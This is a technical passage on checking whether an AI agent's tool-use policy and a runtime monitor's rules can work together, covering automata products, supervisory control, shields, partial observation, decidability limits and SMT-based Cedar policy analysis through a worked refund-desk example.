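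Later results make a much faster test look unlikely. According to de Oliveira Oliveira and Wehar (2020), in *On the Fine Grained Complexity of Finite Automata Non-emptiness of Intersection*, time proportional to *n*² is still the best known for two deterministic automata. They show that an algorithm that runs in time *n*ᵏ⁻ᵉ for *k* automata, for some fixed *k* ≥ 2 and *e* > 0, would speed up the search for a satisfying assignment of a Boolean formula. For two automata and a formula with *v* variables, one splits the assignment into halves and builds an automaton to track each half. Each automaton has roughly 2^(*v*/2) states, so the ordinary product search takes about 2^*v* steps, the same as trying every assignment. An *n*²⁻ᵉ algorithm would need only about 2^((1−*e*/2)*v*) steps. No known algorithm achieves this for general formulas, and many researchers assume that it is impossible even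 for a much more restricted kind of formula.

Wehar reaches the same barrier from a different assumption, which he calls the Binary Space Conjecture. The conjecture is that a deterministic program cannot always simulate a nondeterministic machine with *k* log *n* bits of memory in time *n*ᵏ⁻ᵉ. If that is right, no algorithm can test *k* automata in time *n*ᵏ⁻ᵉ.

Both results are conditional, but Wehar also claims a lower bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture. He had already proved that the problem for an unlimited number of automata needs memory of at least about *n*/(log *n* · log log *n*), where *n* is now the length of the whole input in bits. In 2025 Williams proved that any computation that takes time *t* can run in memory of about √(*t* log *t*). Too fast an algorithm for the automata problem could therefore run in less memory than the problem needs, which gives a minimum time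 of about *n*²/(log³ *n* · (log log *n*)²). The argument is short, but the paper is still a draft, dated January 2026. This nearly quadratic bound is far below the exponential time that the product search can take, so the case against a much faster algorithm still depends on the conjectures.

*On the Fine Grained Complexity of Finite Automata Non-Emptiness of Intersection*, an earlier manuscript (de Oliveira Oliveira and Wehar, 2018), shows that the check takes only about *n* log *n* steps for two automata over an alphabet with a single action, but few agents have just one tool. The lower bounds matter mainly to an operator who keeps adding monitors and expects the check to stay quick, since quadratic time is fast enough for a single monitor and a single policy.

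### Testing inclusion

To test whether L(A) ⊆ L(M), the modeller searches for a trace that the agent policy permits and the monitor rejects. If the monitor is deterministic, the modeller first builds its complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the monitor rejects, by adding one state called "blocked". Every missing entry in the monitor's table now leads to "blocked", which loops on every action and is the only accepting state. The product of the complement and the agent policy has (|*Q*ᴹ| + 1) · |*Q*ᴬ| joint states, and inclusion fails if any joint state that contains "blocked" is reachable.

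With the original refund monitor, the shortest such trace is *lookup*. With the repaired monitor, it is *lookup, refund*, because the agent policy allows refunding an identified customer without asking for their consent. Inclusion therefore still fails with the repaired monitor, even though the desk now works.

Filling in the missing entries does not work for a nondeterministic monitor. Suppose, as in the invoice example, that the monitor keeps two possibilities open after the agent searches the inbox, one in which the agent may forward a message and one in which it may reply. The monitor permits the trace *search, forward* because the first possibility allows it. But if "blocked" is added as before, the second possibility leads to "blocked", so the automaton also accepts the trace as a violation. A correct complement requires first converting the monitor into its deterministic form and counting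 only the empty set of possibilities as "blocked". For a monitor with 20 states, the deterministic form may need more than a million states.

Only the monitor has to be determinized, so a nondeterministic agent policy can go into the product as it is. Deciding inclusion in a nondeterministic automaton is PSPACE-complete, so the blow-up is hard to avoid in the worst case, though a program can build each set of monitor states only when the search reaches it. Checking simulation, the stricter comparison used in security-by-contract, takes polynomial time even with nondeterminism.

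### Traces that never end

Büchi automata can express requirements that are not safety properties, such as "every consent is eventually followed by a refund". They read infinite traces and accept a trace if some run on it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

The standard method for checking a system against a requirement of this kind, which Vardi and Wolper developed, searches for a counterexample. *Two-automaton emptiness check in Spot* (Gillard, 2017) describes the steps in Spot, a software library for automata on infinite traces. A program translates the negation of the requirement into an automaton, forms its product with the model of the system, and tests whether the product accepts any trace. Negating the requirement before translating it avoids having to complement an automaton afterwards.

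The test searches for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. Because there are only finitely many accepting states, a run that visits them infinitely often must repeat one, and the steps between two visits to it form a cycle. Conversely, an agent that reaches such a cycle can repeat it forever. The counterexample therefore has a finite description, consisting of a path to the cycle and the cycle itself.

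For the repaired refund desk, the negated requirement needs an automaton with two states. It starts in "watching", which permits every action. On any *consent* it may move to "owed", an accepting state that permits every action except *refund*. The product has a reachable cycle in which the monitor has recorded consent, the customer is identified, the refund is owed and the agent keeps looking up the record. So the desk, although nonblocking, violates the requirement through the infinite trace *lookup, consent, lookup, lookup, ...*

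The original desk, which never lets the agent do anything, passes this test. Its product has no infinite traces, so none can violate the requirement. It would also pass with any other requirement on infinite traces, even a contradictory one. Before relying on a Büchi check, one should therefore search for deadlocks, or add a "stopped" step that repeats forever wherever no other step is possible.

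If the monitor and the agent policy both have requirements of this kind, it is not enough to look for a joint state that both accept, because a run may satisfy each automaton infinitely often without ever satisfying both at the same moment. Spot handles this by marking transitions, with one kind of mark for each condition. It then looks for a strongly connected component, a set of states in which every state can be reached from every other. If a reachable component contains all the required marks, a run can cycle through it and pass each mark infinitely often.

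### Monitors that change what the agent does

Ligatti and colleagues compare two kinds of program monitor. Truncation automata can only accept an action or halt the program, while edit automata can also insert and suppress actions. At each step, an edit automaton reads its state and the program's next action. It then either outputs an action and leaves the program's action waiting, or removes the program's action without outputting anything. It accepts an action by outputting it and then removing it from the input.

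An edit automaton can hold actions back by pretending to accept a series of steps, then releasing them all once the series is complete and valid. It can therefore enforce some requirements that a truncation automaton cannot, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Ligatti and colleagues note that this does not work for every action. A monitor cannot hold back an email while waiting for the reply, and it cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. The first limit is severe for a language-model agent because most tool calls return something the agent needs for its next step. For example, a monitor could pretend to open a customer's record only by inventing the contents.

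To include such monitors in the product, one models them as transducers, which are automata that read one action and output another. In the notation of Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, *a*▶*b* replaces *a* with *b*, *a*▶• suppresses *a*, and •▶*b* inserts *b*. The ordinary permission to do *a* becomes *a*▶*a*. The states of the product are still pairs, but the two parts no longer always move together:

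- on *a*▶*b*, the agent policy moves on *a*, the monitor moves too, and the outside world sees *b*,
- on *a*▶•, both parts move and the outside world sees nothing, and
- on •▶*b*, only the monitor moves and the outside world sees *b*.

The same search works on this product, and the number of joint states does not grow, but the results need more careful reading. Suppose the shop's original monitor silently suppresses *lookup* when there is no consent, instead of blocking it. The agent proposes *lookup, consent, refund*, and its policy permits each step. Only *consent* and *refund* are carried out, in that order. There is no deadlock and the refund is reachable, but the shop has paid a customer without looking up their record.

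Insertion causes a similar problem. If the monitor responds to *lookup* by first inserting *consent*, the desk asks for consent before anyone has identified the customer, which the agent policy forbids. The modeller can catch both faults by adding a second copy of the agent policy that reads the released actions. With that copy in the product, the refund is again unreachable. Editing can't remove the contradiction, because only the empty trace satisfies both sets of rules.

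Aceto and colleagues also give an example in which a server waits for its first request on one port while the monitor allows requests only on another, so neither can proceed. Another of their monitors unblocks a waiting server by inserting a default request. They prove that monitors which only disable actions can enforce every safety property in the class they study, so insertion isn't needed for safety there, though it can keep the system running.

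### Ways to search less

A program can search the product while building it. In this on-the-fly search, it computes each joint state only when it reaches it, so it never computes or stores unreachable ones. For the original refund desk, it would compute one joint state out of four. With a dozen monitors, it can skip far more, since the rules may exclude most combinations of the monitors' states. Gillard adds that the models themselves may be too large to store, in which case the program generates them during the search as well.

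An on-the-fly search can also stop at the first fault. Gillard's version searches depth-first, groups states into strongly connected components as it discovers loops, and stops as soon as one component contains all the required marks. Spot allows an automaton at most 32 kinds of marks, and a product needs the kinds of both parts, so Spot could not build some products. Gillard's function avoids this limit by testing the product without creating it as an automaton.

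The same idea can speed up the nonblocking check, because a blocking product always has a reachable strongly connected component with no finished state and no transitions leaving it. A depth-first search can report such a component as soon as it has explored it, without a separate backward pass. Showing that no fault exists takes longer, because the search must visit every reachable joint state.

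Symbolic search addresses this by handling many joint states at once. It encodes each joint state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a Boolean formula over those bits. The formula is often stored as a binary decision diagram, a graph that shares repeated parts of the formula. The program computes a formula for all successors of the states reached so far, and repeats this until no new states appear. The deadlocks are the unfinished states that satisfy the final formula and have no successor. If 30 monitors each record one independent yes or no, and every combination is reachable, an explicit search has to visit more than a billion states, while the formula for that set is just "true". Symbolic search saves memory and time when the reachable sets have short descriptions, but for other systems the diagrams can grow exponentially.

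A third approach, from *Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Deadlock* (Chaki and Sinha, 2006), avoids putting all the parts of the system together by replacing one of them with a smaller summary. The summary has to contain more than traces. Suppose the monitor's response to *lookup* depends on whether the account is flagged, a detail that the model leaves out. After the lookup, the monitor permits only *consent* for one kind of account and only *refund* for the other. The traces *lookup, consent* and *lookup, refund* are both possible, so comparing traces reveals no problem with an agent policy that permits only *consent* after the lookup. But the agent gets stuck whenever the monitor permits only *refund*.

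Chaki and Sinha therefore record failures. A failure is a pair of a trace and a set of actions that the system may refuse after it. A system can deadlock exactly when, after some trace, it may refuse the whole alphabet. When two parts run together, an action is impossible if either part refuses it, so they deadlock when their refusals between them cover every action. At the start of the original refund desk the monitor refuses *lookup* and *refund*, the agent policy refuses *consent* and *refund*, and that accounts for all three. (This definition has no finished states, so a task that simply ends also counts as a deadlock unless the modeller adds a step that repeats after completion.)

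The method shows that two parts never deadlock together by finding an automaton *H*, called an assumption, that meets two conditions. The first part must never deadlock when it runs with *H*, and every failure of the second part must also be a failure of *H*. *H* can therefore refuse anything the second part can refuse, so any deadlock between the two parts would also occur between the first part and *H*. A learning algorithm constructs *H* automatically by checking whether particular failures belong in the assumption, building a candidate and correcting it with counterexamples. This process terminates because a unique weakest assumption exists, the one that restricts the second part least, and a finite automaton can represent it.

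Earlier methods could turn deadlock detection into an ordinary comparison of traces, but according to Chaki and Sinha they required additional components and an exponential number of new actions. Their own method needs neither, and they report encouraging results on benchmarks that include an embedded operating system and Linux device drivers. The saving depends on whether a small assumption exists. If the first part depends on nearly every detail of the second, the assumption can become so large that the method saves nothing over searching the full product.

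## Events the agent does not control

So far, the agent has chosen every step. A real refund also depends on the bank, which may pay the money or reject the transfer, and neither the agent nor the monitor controls which. If a search of the product finds a trace that ends in a finished state, the agent may be able to follow it only when the bank responds as the trace requires.

Outside events can also make an action jointly permitted. If a customer of the original refund desk volunteers consent, the monitor moves to "consent held", both the monitor and the policy permit *lookup*, and a refund can follow. Comparing what the monitor and the policy permit at the start is therefore no longer enough to determine whether they will ever permit an action together.

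### A refund that the bank may reject

The next example adds the bank to the repaired desk, whose monitor permits *lookup* without consent, and extends the agent policy. A refund now leads to "awaiting payment", where the agent waits for the bank. The bank reports either *paid*, which completes the task, or *failed*, which leads to "retry". In "retry", the policy permits only *refund*, because its author wanted the agent to settle the debt before doing anything else. A dash in the table marks a step that the policy doesn't permit or that can't occur.

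| Agent policy's state | lookup | consent | refund | paid | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unidentified (start) | → identified | – | – | – | – |
| identified | → identified | → identified | → awaiting payment | – | – |
| awaiting payment | – | – | – | → finished | → retry |
| retry | – | – | → awaiting payment | – | – |
| finished | – | – | – | – | – |

The bank events *paid* and *failed* do not change the monitor's state. The monitor has two states and the policy has five, so there are ten joint states, and the search reaches six of them.

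| Monitor, agent policy | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| no consent, unidentified (start) | lookup |
| no consent, identified | lookup, consent |
| consent held, identified | lookup, consent, refund |
| no consent, awaiting payment | paid, failed |
| no consent, finished | none, and none needed |
| no consent, retry | none |

The trace *lookup, consent, refund, paid* finishes the task, but *lookup, consent, refund, failed* ends in a deadlock because the failed attempt has used up the customer's consent. The monitor now requires a new consent, while the policy permits only *refund*. The agent can't prevent this by asking for consent twice beforehand, since the monitor records only whether it holds a consent, not how many.

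A modelling mistake can hide this deadlock. If the modeller adds *paid* to the monitor's table but forgets *failed*, the missing entry is treated as blocking that event. The search then reports that the desk is nonblocking, even though the monitor cannot stop a bank from rejecting a transfer.

With the tables filled in correctly, the ordinary search finds the deadlock, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's steps from the bank's. The distinction matters for the repair. In the earlier example, a new rule against *lookup* kept the agent out of the dead end, but no rule for the agent can forbid *failed*, because that step is the bank's.

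### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham founded the theory of supervisory control in the 1980s for systems of this kind. The system to be controlled, called the plant and written *G*, produces a sequence of events. After each trace, a supervisor chooses which events may come next. It can disable controllable events (here *lookup*, *consent* and *refund*) but must always leave uncontrollable ones (*paid* and *failed*) enabled. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) compare supervisors to parents, who can take options away but can't make anything happen.

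For the refund desk, the plant is the product of the monitor and the agent policy, including the bank's reports. A supervisor adds a third set of rules to those of the monitor and the policy, and we can use the theory to determine whether any such addition would fix the desk.

Not every set of traces is within a supervisor's power. A set *K* of traces of *G* is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. With Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events, L(*G*) for the traces of the plant and pre(*K*) for the beginnings of traces in *K*, the condition is

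pre(*K*)Σᵤ ∩ L(*G*) ⊆ pre(*K*).

Controllability requires that if a permitted trace can be followed by an uncontrollable event, the longer trace is also permitted. The set of all the desk's traces without *failed* is not controllable, because it contains *lookup, consent, refund*, and the bank can add *failed* to that trace. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) states the basic theorem that a supervisor can achieve exactly a given nonempty, prefix-closed set of traces if and only if the set is controllable.

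A supervisor can still decide how the system responds to an uncontrollable event. In an example from *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016), a machine sometimes breaks down, and nobody can prevent it. The supervisor counts the breakdowns and disables *dismantle* until there have been *n*. After that, it enables *dismantle* and disables *repair*.

Ehlers and colleagues point out that if safety were the only aim, one would need to try only the supervisor that disables everything it can. That supervisor may bring the plant to a halt, so the standard problem is to find one that is safe, keeps the system nonblocking and disables as little as possible.

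If any solution exists, there is a single least restrictive one, formed by taking the union of the traces of all solutions. Any uncontrollable event that follows a trace in the union stays inside whichever solution the trace came from, so the union is controllable. That solution also provides a way to finish, so the union is nonblocking. The union is therefore a solution, and it contains every other. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) calls it the supremal supervisor.

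A program can compute it by deleting joint states from the product.

1. Delete every joint state from which the remaining transitions lead to no finished state.
2. Delete every joint state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted one.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing more disappears. If the start is gone, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, disable every controllable event that leads to a deleted joint state.

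Both kinds of deletion must be repeated because each can make the other necessary. Deleting a state because of an uncontrollable event may remove the only route to completion from earlier states. Deleting those states may then leave others with uncontrollable events that lead to deleted states.

On the refund desk, step 1 deletes the deadlock state, "no consent, retry". Step 2 deletes "no consent, awaiting payment", because the event *failed* leads from there to the deadlock. The finished state could only be reached through "no consent, awaiting payment", so in the next round step 1 deletes "consent held, identified", "no consent, identified" and the start. Only the finished state remains, and nothing leads to it. Adding rules cannot make this desk nonblocking, so someone has to grant a new permission.

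The outcome looks different if the shop also marks the start as finished, as modellers often do for systems that return to their starting point after each task. The start then survives, and the largest remaining behaviour is {ε}, in which the agent never opens a case. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* contains a specification with the same result. A tool that checks only whether a supervisor exists would report that one does, so the modeller should also check that the surviving behaviour contains a refund.

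### A bank that always refuses

The shop can repair the desk by letting the agent ask for consent in "retry". Then *consent* leads from "no consent, retry" to "consent held, retry", and *refund* leads from there back to "no consent, awaiting payment". The search now reaches seven joint states. Each has a route to the finished state, so the product is nonblocking and the deletion procedure removes nothing.

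(The shop could instead change the monitor so that only *paid* uses up a consent. That also removes the deadlock and spares the customer a second question. But the monitor would then permit another *refund* while the first is still pending, and only the agent policy would stand in the way of a double payment.)

Even after the repair, the customer may never get the money. If the bank rejects every transfer, the agent repeats *consent, refund, failed* forever. The product is still nonblocking, because the bank could always accept the next transfer.

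A stronger requirement is that the agent can reach a finished state whatever the environment does. In game terms, the agent and the environment are opponents, and the agent must have a winning strategy. In the refund desk, every unfinished joint state that has a next step allows either only actions or only reports, so it is always clear whose turn it is. A program can find the winning states by working backwards from the finished ones.

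1. Start with the finished states.
2. Add a state where the agent moves if at least one of its actions leads to a state already in the set.
3. Add a state where the environment moves if every event that can occur there leads to a state already in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops growing. The agent can force completion from the start exactly when the start is in the set.

For the repaired desk, the procedure starts with the state "no consent, finished" and adds no other states. The only transition into that state is *paid*, but the bank could report *failed* instead, which leads outside the set. The agent therefore can't force completion, and no rule about *lookup*, *consent* and *refund* would change that.

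The requirement may be too strict, since few banks reject transfers forever without a reason. The modeller can instead assume that the bank eventually pays if the agent keeps asking. An agent that keeps renewing the consent and retrying will then finish. Similarly, if every step possible in a joint state has a fixed probability above zero, a finite nonblocking product reaches a finished state with probability 1. This is because every reachable joint state has a route of bounded length to completion, and the probability of not having completed such a route shrinks to zero as the run continues. The probability assumption applies to the agent's steps as well as the bank's, so the result doesn't cover an agent that never retries, or a bank that rejects every transfer because the account is closed.

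The customer's consent is also partly an outside event. A more accurate model would split it into the agent's question, which the agent controls, and the customer's answers *yes* and *no*, which it doesn't. If the agent may ask again after *no*, the product can remain nonblocking even though a customer who always refuses never gets a refund. A designer would reasonably mark a final refusal as a finished state, because the agent has nothing left to do.

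Games for completion also lack the single least restrictive solution of supervisory control. Suppose the bank always pays. Then for every number *n*, the agent can finish by following a strategy of looking up the record at most *n* more times, asking for consent and paying. But a strategy that permitted everything these strategies permit would set no limit on lookups, so an agent following it could look up records for ever and never finish. Ehlers and colleagues translate the basic supervisory control problem into a game, but they have to add the requirement of maximal permissiveness separately.

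### Shields for learned agents

A shield applies the game view to safety instead of completion. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2015) introduced the shield as a component that corrects a running system's outputs when they would break a requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In that paper, a preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe.

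An action can be unsafe without breaking any rule itself. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has some strategy that keeps the run among acceptable states whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions after which the agent can stay safe forever. A monitor that only checks the next step against its rules would let the agent enter an acceptable state from which it can't guarantee avoiding an unacceptable one later, while the shield would block the action that leads there.

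In the first version of the payment desk, a shield set to avoid the deadlock blocks *refund* in "consent held, identified". Neither rule set forbids the action there, but the bank might answer *failed*, which could lead to the deadlock. The shield replaces the deadlock with an endless loop in which the agent can look up records and ask for consent but never pays anyone. The deletion procedure of supervisory control also requires a way to finish, so it correctly reports that no solution exists.

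In a safe state, a shield of this kind always has at least one action to offer when the agent must move, because otherwise the state would not count as safe. The shield may have none if the initial state is already unsafe, in which case no shield can give the guarantee. The same can happen if the environment does something the model ruled out, such as sending a third kind of report, and moves the system into a state from which no strategy is safe. The shield then has no correct choice, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should stop, call a human or take the least dangerous action available. Stopping can also have consequences, for example if a payment is pending.

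In a random environment, requiring absolute safety may rule out almost every action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probabilities instead. In one of its test worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the analysis computes the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in. The agent then trains under shields with different risk thresholds. In another world, an adversary hunts the agent, and the shield is computed for the adversary's best possible play. The software computes the shield once, before training, from a model that it generates automatically. This is much easier for a grid world, whose program contains all the rules, than for a bank.

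### The helpful environment

De Alfaro and Henzinger took a more optimistic view in *Interface Automata* (2001). They regard two software components as compatible if the components can work together without error in at least one environment. To check this, a program builds the product of the two components, marks the error states, and removes every state from which the components could reach an error by their own steps without the environment being able to prevent it. If the initial state remains, the components are compatible, and the remaining product describes what they need from their environment.

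In their setting, an error occurs when one component sends an output that the other can't accept. Applied literally to a monitor, this definition would make every blocked proposal an error, which is too strict for the same reason that inclusion is. If deadlock is the error instead, the first payment desk passes, because only *failed* leads to the deadlock and a bank that never reports *failed* prevents it.

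| Question | "Retry" permits only *refund* | "Retry" also permits *consent* |
|---|---|---|
| Can a helpful bank keep the agent out of deadlock? | yes | yes |
| Does completion always remain possible, whatever the bank has reported? | no | yes |
| Can the agent force completion against any bank? | no | no |

A "yes" in the top row is of little use to a shop that can't choose how its bank behaves. But the calculation also produces the assumption the answer depends on, and the shop can raise that assumption with the bank or test it against old payment records. The optimistic view is more useful when the environment is another program that hasn't been written yet, because its author can still write it to satisfy the assumption.

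### What these questions cost

Solving a game for completion takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, because the program handles each transition only once. For each state where the environment moves, it counts the transitions not yet known to lead to a winning state, and marks the state as winning when the count reaches zero. The deletion procedure for supervisors may need to search the product again in each round, and there can be as many rounds as states, so a simple implementation takes at most quadratic time. The product itself can still grow exponentially with the number of monitors.

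Requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL) take much more computation to check. An LTL formula is satisfiable if some run makes it true, and realizable if the system has a strategy that makes it true whatever the environment does. "The bank eventually reports *paid*" is satisfiable, but the agent can't realize it. Deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, while deciding realizability is complete for doubly exponential time, a result dating back to work by Pnueli and Rosner in 1989. In the worst case, the time to check realizability grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length *n*.

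Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar found an exception in 2006. Their formulas require, roughly, that if the environment does certain things infinitely often, the system must also do certain things infinitely often. The computation for these formulas takes time about cubic in the number of states. They suit an agent that can do its job only if its environment behaves reasonably. A modeller can also avoid long formulas by writing the rules as automata from the start, as in the refund desk example.

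### When the monitor cannot see everything

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor sees every event, but a real monitor may see only the tool calls that pass through it. The theory represents this with a projection *P*. *Sequences that Lead to Failure in Decentralized Supervisory Control* (Mohammadi, 2003) defines *P* as a function that erases from a trace all the events the supervisor can't observe. The supervisor can't distinguish two traces with the same projection, so it must make the same decision after both.

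Suppose the monitor itself has to prevent double payments but receives no reports from the bank. It should block *refund* after *lookup, consent, refund, paid* and permit it after *lookup, consent, refund, failed*. No monitor can do this, however much memory it has, because it sees both traces as *lookup, consent, refund*. The required behaviour is therefore not observable. A set of traces is observable if the supervisor never has to permit a controllable event after one permitted trace and block it after another that looks the same. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the theorem that a supervisor can achieve a specification if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable.

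Under partial observation, there may also be no single least restrictive monitor. Suppose a shop's monitor can switch off *voucher* and *refund*, but gets no record when the agent issues a voucher. The customer must not receive a voucher followed by a refund. The shop has to choose between a monitor that permits only *voucher* and one that permits only *refund*, both of which are safe. No safe monitor permits everything that either of them does, because it would have to permit *refund* at the start and forbid it after a voucher it could not see.

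According to Rudie and Willems (1993), Tsitsiklis had shown that for a single supervisor with partial observation, deciding whether a solution exists takes polynomial time for one special type of problem but is intractable in general. They add that no polynomial-time algorithm produces the supervisors themselves. Checking a finished monitor is easier. If the monitor doesn't observe an event, its automaton stays in the same state when the event occurs, as the refund monitor's does for *paid* and *failed*, and the product search works unchanged.

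### Two supervisors with different views

Several supervisors may each observe only part of what happens. In the usual arrangement, an event can occur only if none of them disables it, just as an agent with two monitors needs the approval of both. The supervisors can then achieve a specification only if it is co-observable, which means that whenever they must stop an event, at least one supervisor able to disable the event can determine from its own observations that it must do so.

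If the condition fails, a program can produce a witness, which consists of an illegal trace and legal traces that look the same to the supervisors concerned. Mohammadi wrote such a program for two supervisors, so that engineers could see what to change in a system. She also modelled three communication protocols, but the program could be used on them only in theory, and she checked them by hand.

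Whether suitable supervisors exist depends on what they are required to do. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) examines this dependence for plants that are finite automata. In many of the paper's problems, the designer specifies a range of acceptable behaviour instead of one exact behaviour. The supervisors must permit every trace in a set *A* and no trace outside a larger set *E*. Finite automata describe both sets.

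| Supervisors | What they must achieve | Can a program always decide whether they exist? |
|---|---|---|
| one | traces between *A* and *E*, blocking allowed | yes |
| one | complete traces within *E*, nonblocking | yes |
| two or more | exactly *E*, nonblocking | yes |
| two or more | traces between *A* and *E*, blocking allowed | yes |
| two or more | complete traces between *A* and *E*, nonblocking | no |

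The inputs to the undecidable problem in the last row are a finite automaton *G*, the events that each of two supervisors can observe and disable, and two sets *A* ⊆ *E* of complete traces of *G*. The problem is to decide whether two supervisors exist such that the controlled system's complete traces include all of *A* and stay within *E*, and every trace the controlled system allows can be extended to a complete one. No algorithm does this correctly for every input. Rohloff and Lafortune report two independent proofs, one of which works even when *A* is empty. *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (Thistle, 2005) also treats this limit.

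A related problem, joint observability, helps show how undecidability can arise from finite automata. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) considers two observers who each keep a complete log of the events they see. A set of traces is jointly observable if someone who later receives both logs can always tell whether the trace was good or bad. The logs don't show how the events in one were interleaved with those in the other. Checking joint observability is undecidable with two or more observers. It is decidable with one, and Tripakis adds in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that a program can then also construct a finite-state observer.

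One can show that joint observability is undecidable with Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable puzzle. Given a numbered list of pairs of words (*u*₁, *w*₁), (*u*₂, *w*₂) and so on, the task is to find a nonempty sequence of numbers for which the *u* words, joined together, spell the same text as the *w* words. One can leave out puzzles with a pair of identical words, since that pair is already a solution. Let each good trace consist of *u* words and each bad trace of *w* words, with every word followed by its number. One observer sees only letters and the other only numbers, so some good trace and some bad trace produce the same two logs exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that decided joint observability would therefore solve every such puzzle, even though small finite automata recognise both kinds of trace.

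*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026), a recent preprint, reports undecidability even when each of two observers sends only a single bit to a centre, which answers yes if the bits differ. The undecidable question is whether the observers can choose their bits so that the centre is always right. If the centre instead combines the bits with "and" or "or", the problem is decidable, in time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of observers. The decidable case covers a stack of monitors in which any one can block an action, because such a stack uses "and".

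An operator can still check a monitor and an agent policy that already exist as finite automata, because their product is finite and the search always ends. The undecidability applies to a program that must construct the rules for both sides. Yin notes that this problem also becomes decidable if each side may use only a fixed amount of memory, because the program can then try every possible pair, though the number of pairs grows so fast that the method soon becomes impractical.

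## Policies with data, counters and clocks that can still be checked

A real tool call carries data, such as an amount and a recipient, and most rules about money depend on that data. The automata so far treated *refund* as a single action. If every possible amount counted as a separate action, the alphabet and the set of joint states could both be infinite, and the search might never end. For several useful kinds of rule, a program can still give a complete answer, because the rules divide the possible values into finitely many cases.

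### Rules that ignore history

A guard is a condition on an action's data, for example that the amount is at most 500. If neither the monitor nor the agent policy refers to the past, each has a single state, and they both permit some *refund* exactly when some data *x* satisfies both guards. The data must also fit the tool's schema, which lists the fields of a call and the values they can take. The question is then whether a single formula has a solution:

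φᴹ(*x*) ∧ φᴬ(*x*) ∧ φᵀ(*x*)

Here φᴹ is the monitor's guard, φᴬ is the agent policy's guard and φᵀ is the tool's schema. Suppose the monitor permits refunds of at most 50 dollars, while the policy uses *refund* only for amounts of at least 100 dollars and issues smaller sums as store credit. No amount satisfies both guards. The schema can also rule out every amount that both guards allow. If the monitor of a test account permits only amounts below one dollar and the policy requires an amount above zero, fifty cents satisfies both, but no amount remains if the tool accepts only whole dollars.

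A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can answer such questions. Each theory fixes the meaning of one kind of data, such as integers or strings. The solver first treats each elementary condition, such as "amount ≤ 50", as simply true or false, and looks for truth values that make the whole formula true. It then checks whether actual data can produce those values. If so, it returns the data, which gives the operator a concrete call that both sides permit. If not, it adds a constraint that rules out the conflicting values and tries others. When none remain, the formula has no solution. This process always ends for some theories, including linear integer arithmetic, but it can take exponential time.

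A solution shows only that some refund is permitted. Suppose the monitor caps each refund at 500 dollars and the policy refunds orders only in full. An order of 300 dollars satisfies the formula, but a customer with an order of 700 dollars gets nothing. Since the agent doesn't choose the order's total, the modeller should also check whether the schema allows a total for which no refund is permitted, which here means any total above 500 dollars.

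### Cedar and its proofs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses this method for Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. A Cedar policy set consists of permit and forbid rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The rules have no side effects and no general loops, so a program can translate them into formulas for which a correct solver can always reach an answer. On the paper's example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

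*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses of Cedar rules, built at AWS and proved correct in Lean. One of them, "disjoint", checks whether two policy sets have no allowed request in common. An operator could use it to test for overlap by writing the monitor as one set and the agent's policy as the other. The two must stay separate, because a single set allows a request if any of its permit rules does, unless a forbid rule blocks it. Merging two lists of permit rules would therefore allow whatever either list allows and hide the conflict between them.

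Torlak explains the translation with a simpler analysis, which checks whether a policy denies everything. The example policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The formula requires a course in the category "CS" with level "100", and the solver returns one called "Lean 101". But in the same solution, a category called "All" is its own ancestor, which no real database would allow. A formula that excluded such loops for every possible category could make the solver time out or return "unknown", so the program excludes them only for the categories and other items that the rules can refer to. It then removes any remaining loops from the solution before showing it to the user. The proof must show that removing them never changes what the rules permit.

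The analyses are sound and complete. For "disjoint", soundness means that if the program reports no overlap, no well-formed request gets through both sets. Completeness means that if it reports an overlap, the request it presents gets through both. The theorems assume that the solver is correct. They also apply to the Lean version, while AWS runs a Rust rewrite and tests it daily against the Lean version on random inputs.

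A demonstration tool ran the other four analyses on eight example applications and found possible authoring mistakes in three of them. In each application, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

### Cedar Analysis and AgentCore Policy

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit that developers can run on their own rules. Three of its findings concern rules that leave nothing permitted:

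- an impossible condition, where a permit rule contradicts itself and so never allows a request,
- a forbid override, where a forbid rule denies everything that a permit rule allows, and
- a complete denial, where the whole set denies every request of a certain kind, such as every refund.

If an operator writes the agent policy as permit rules and the monitor as forbid rules in the same set, a complete denial of *refund* means the two never permit a refund together. A forbid override is less conclusive because another permit rule may still allow some refunds.

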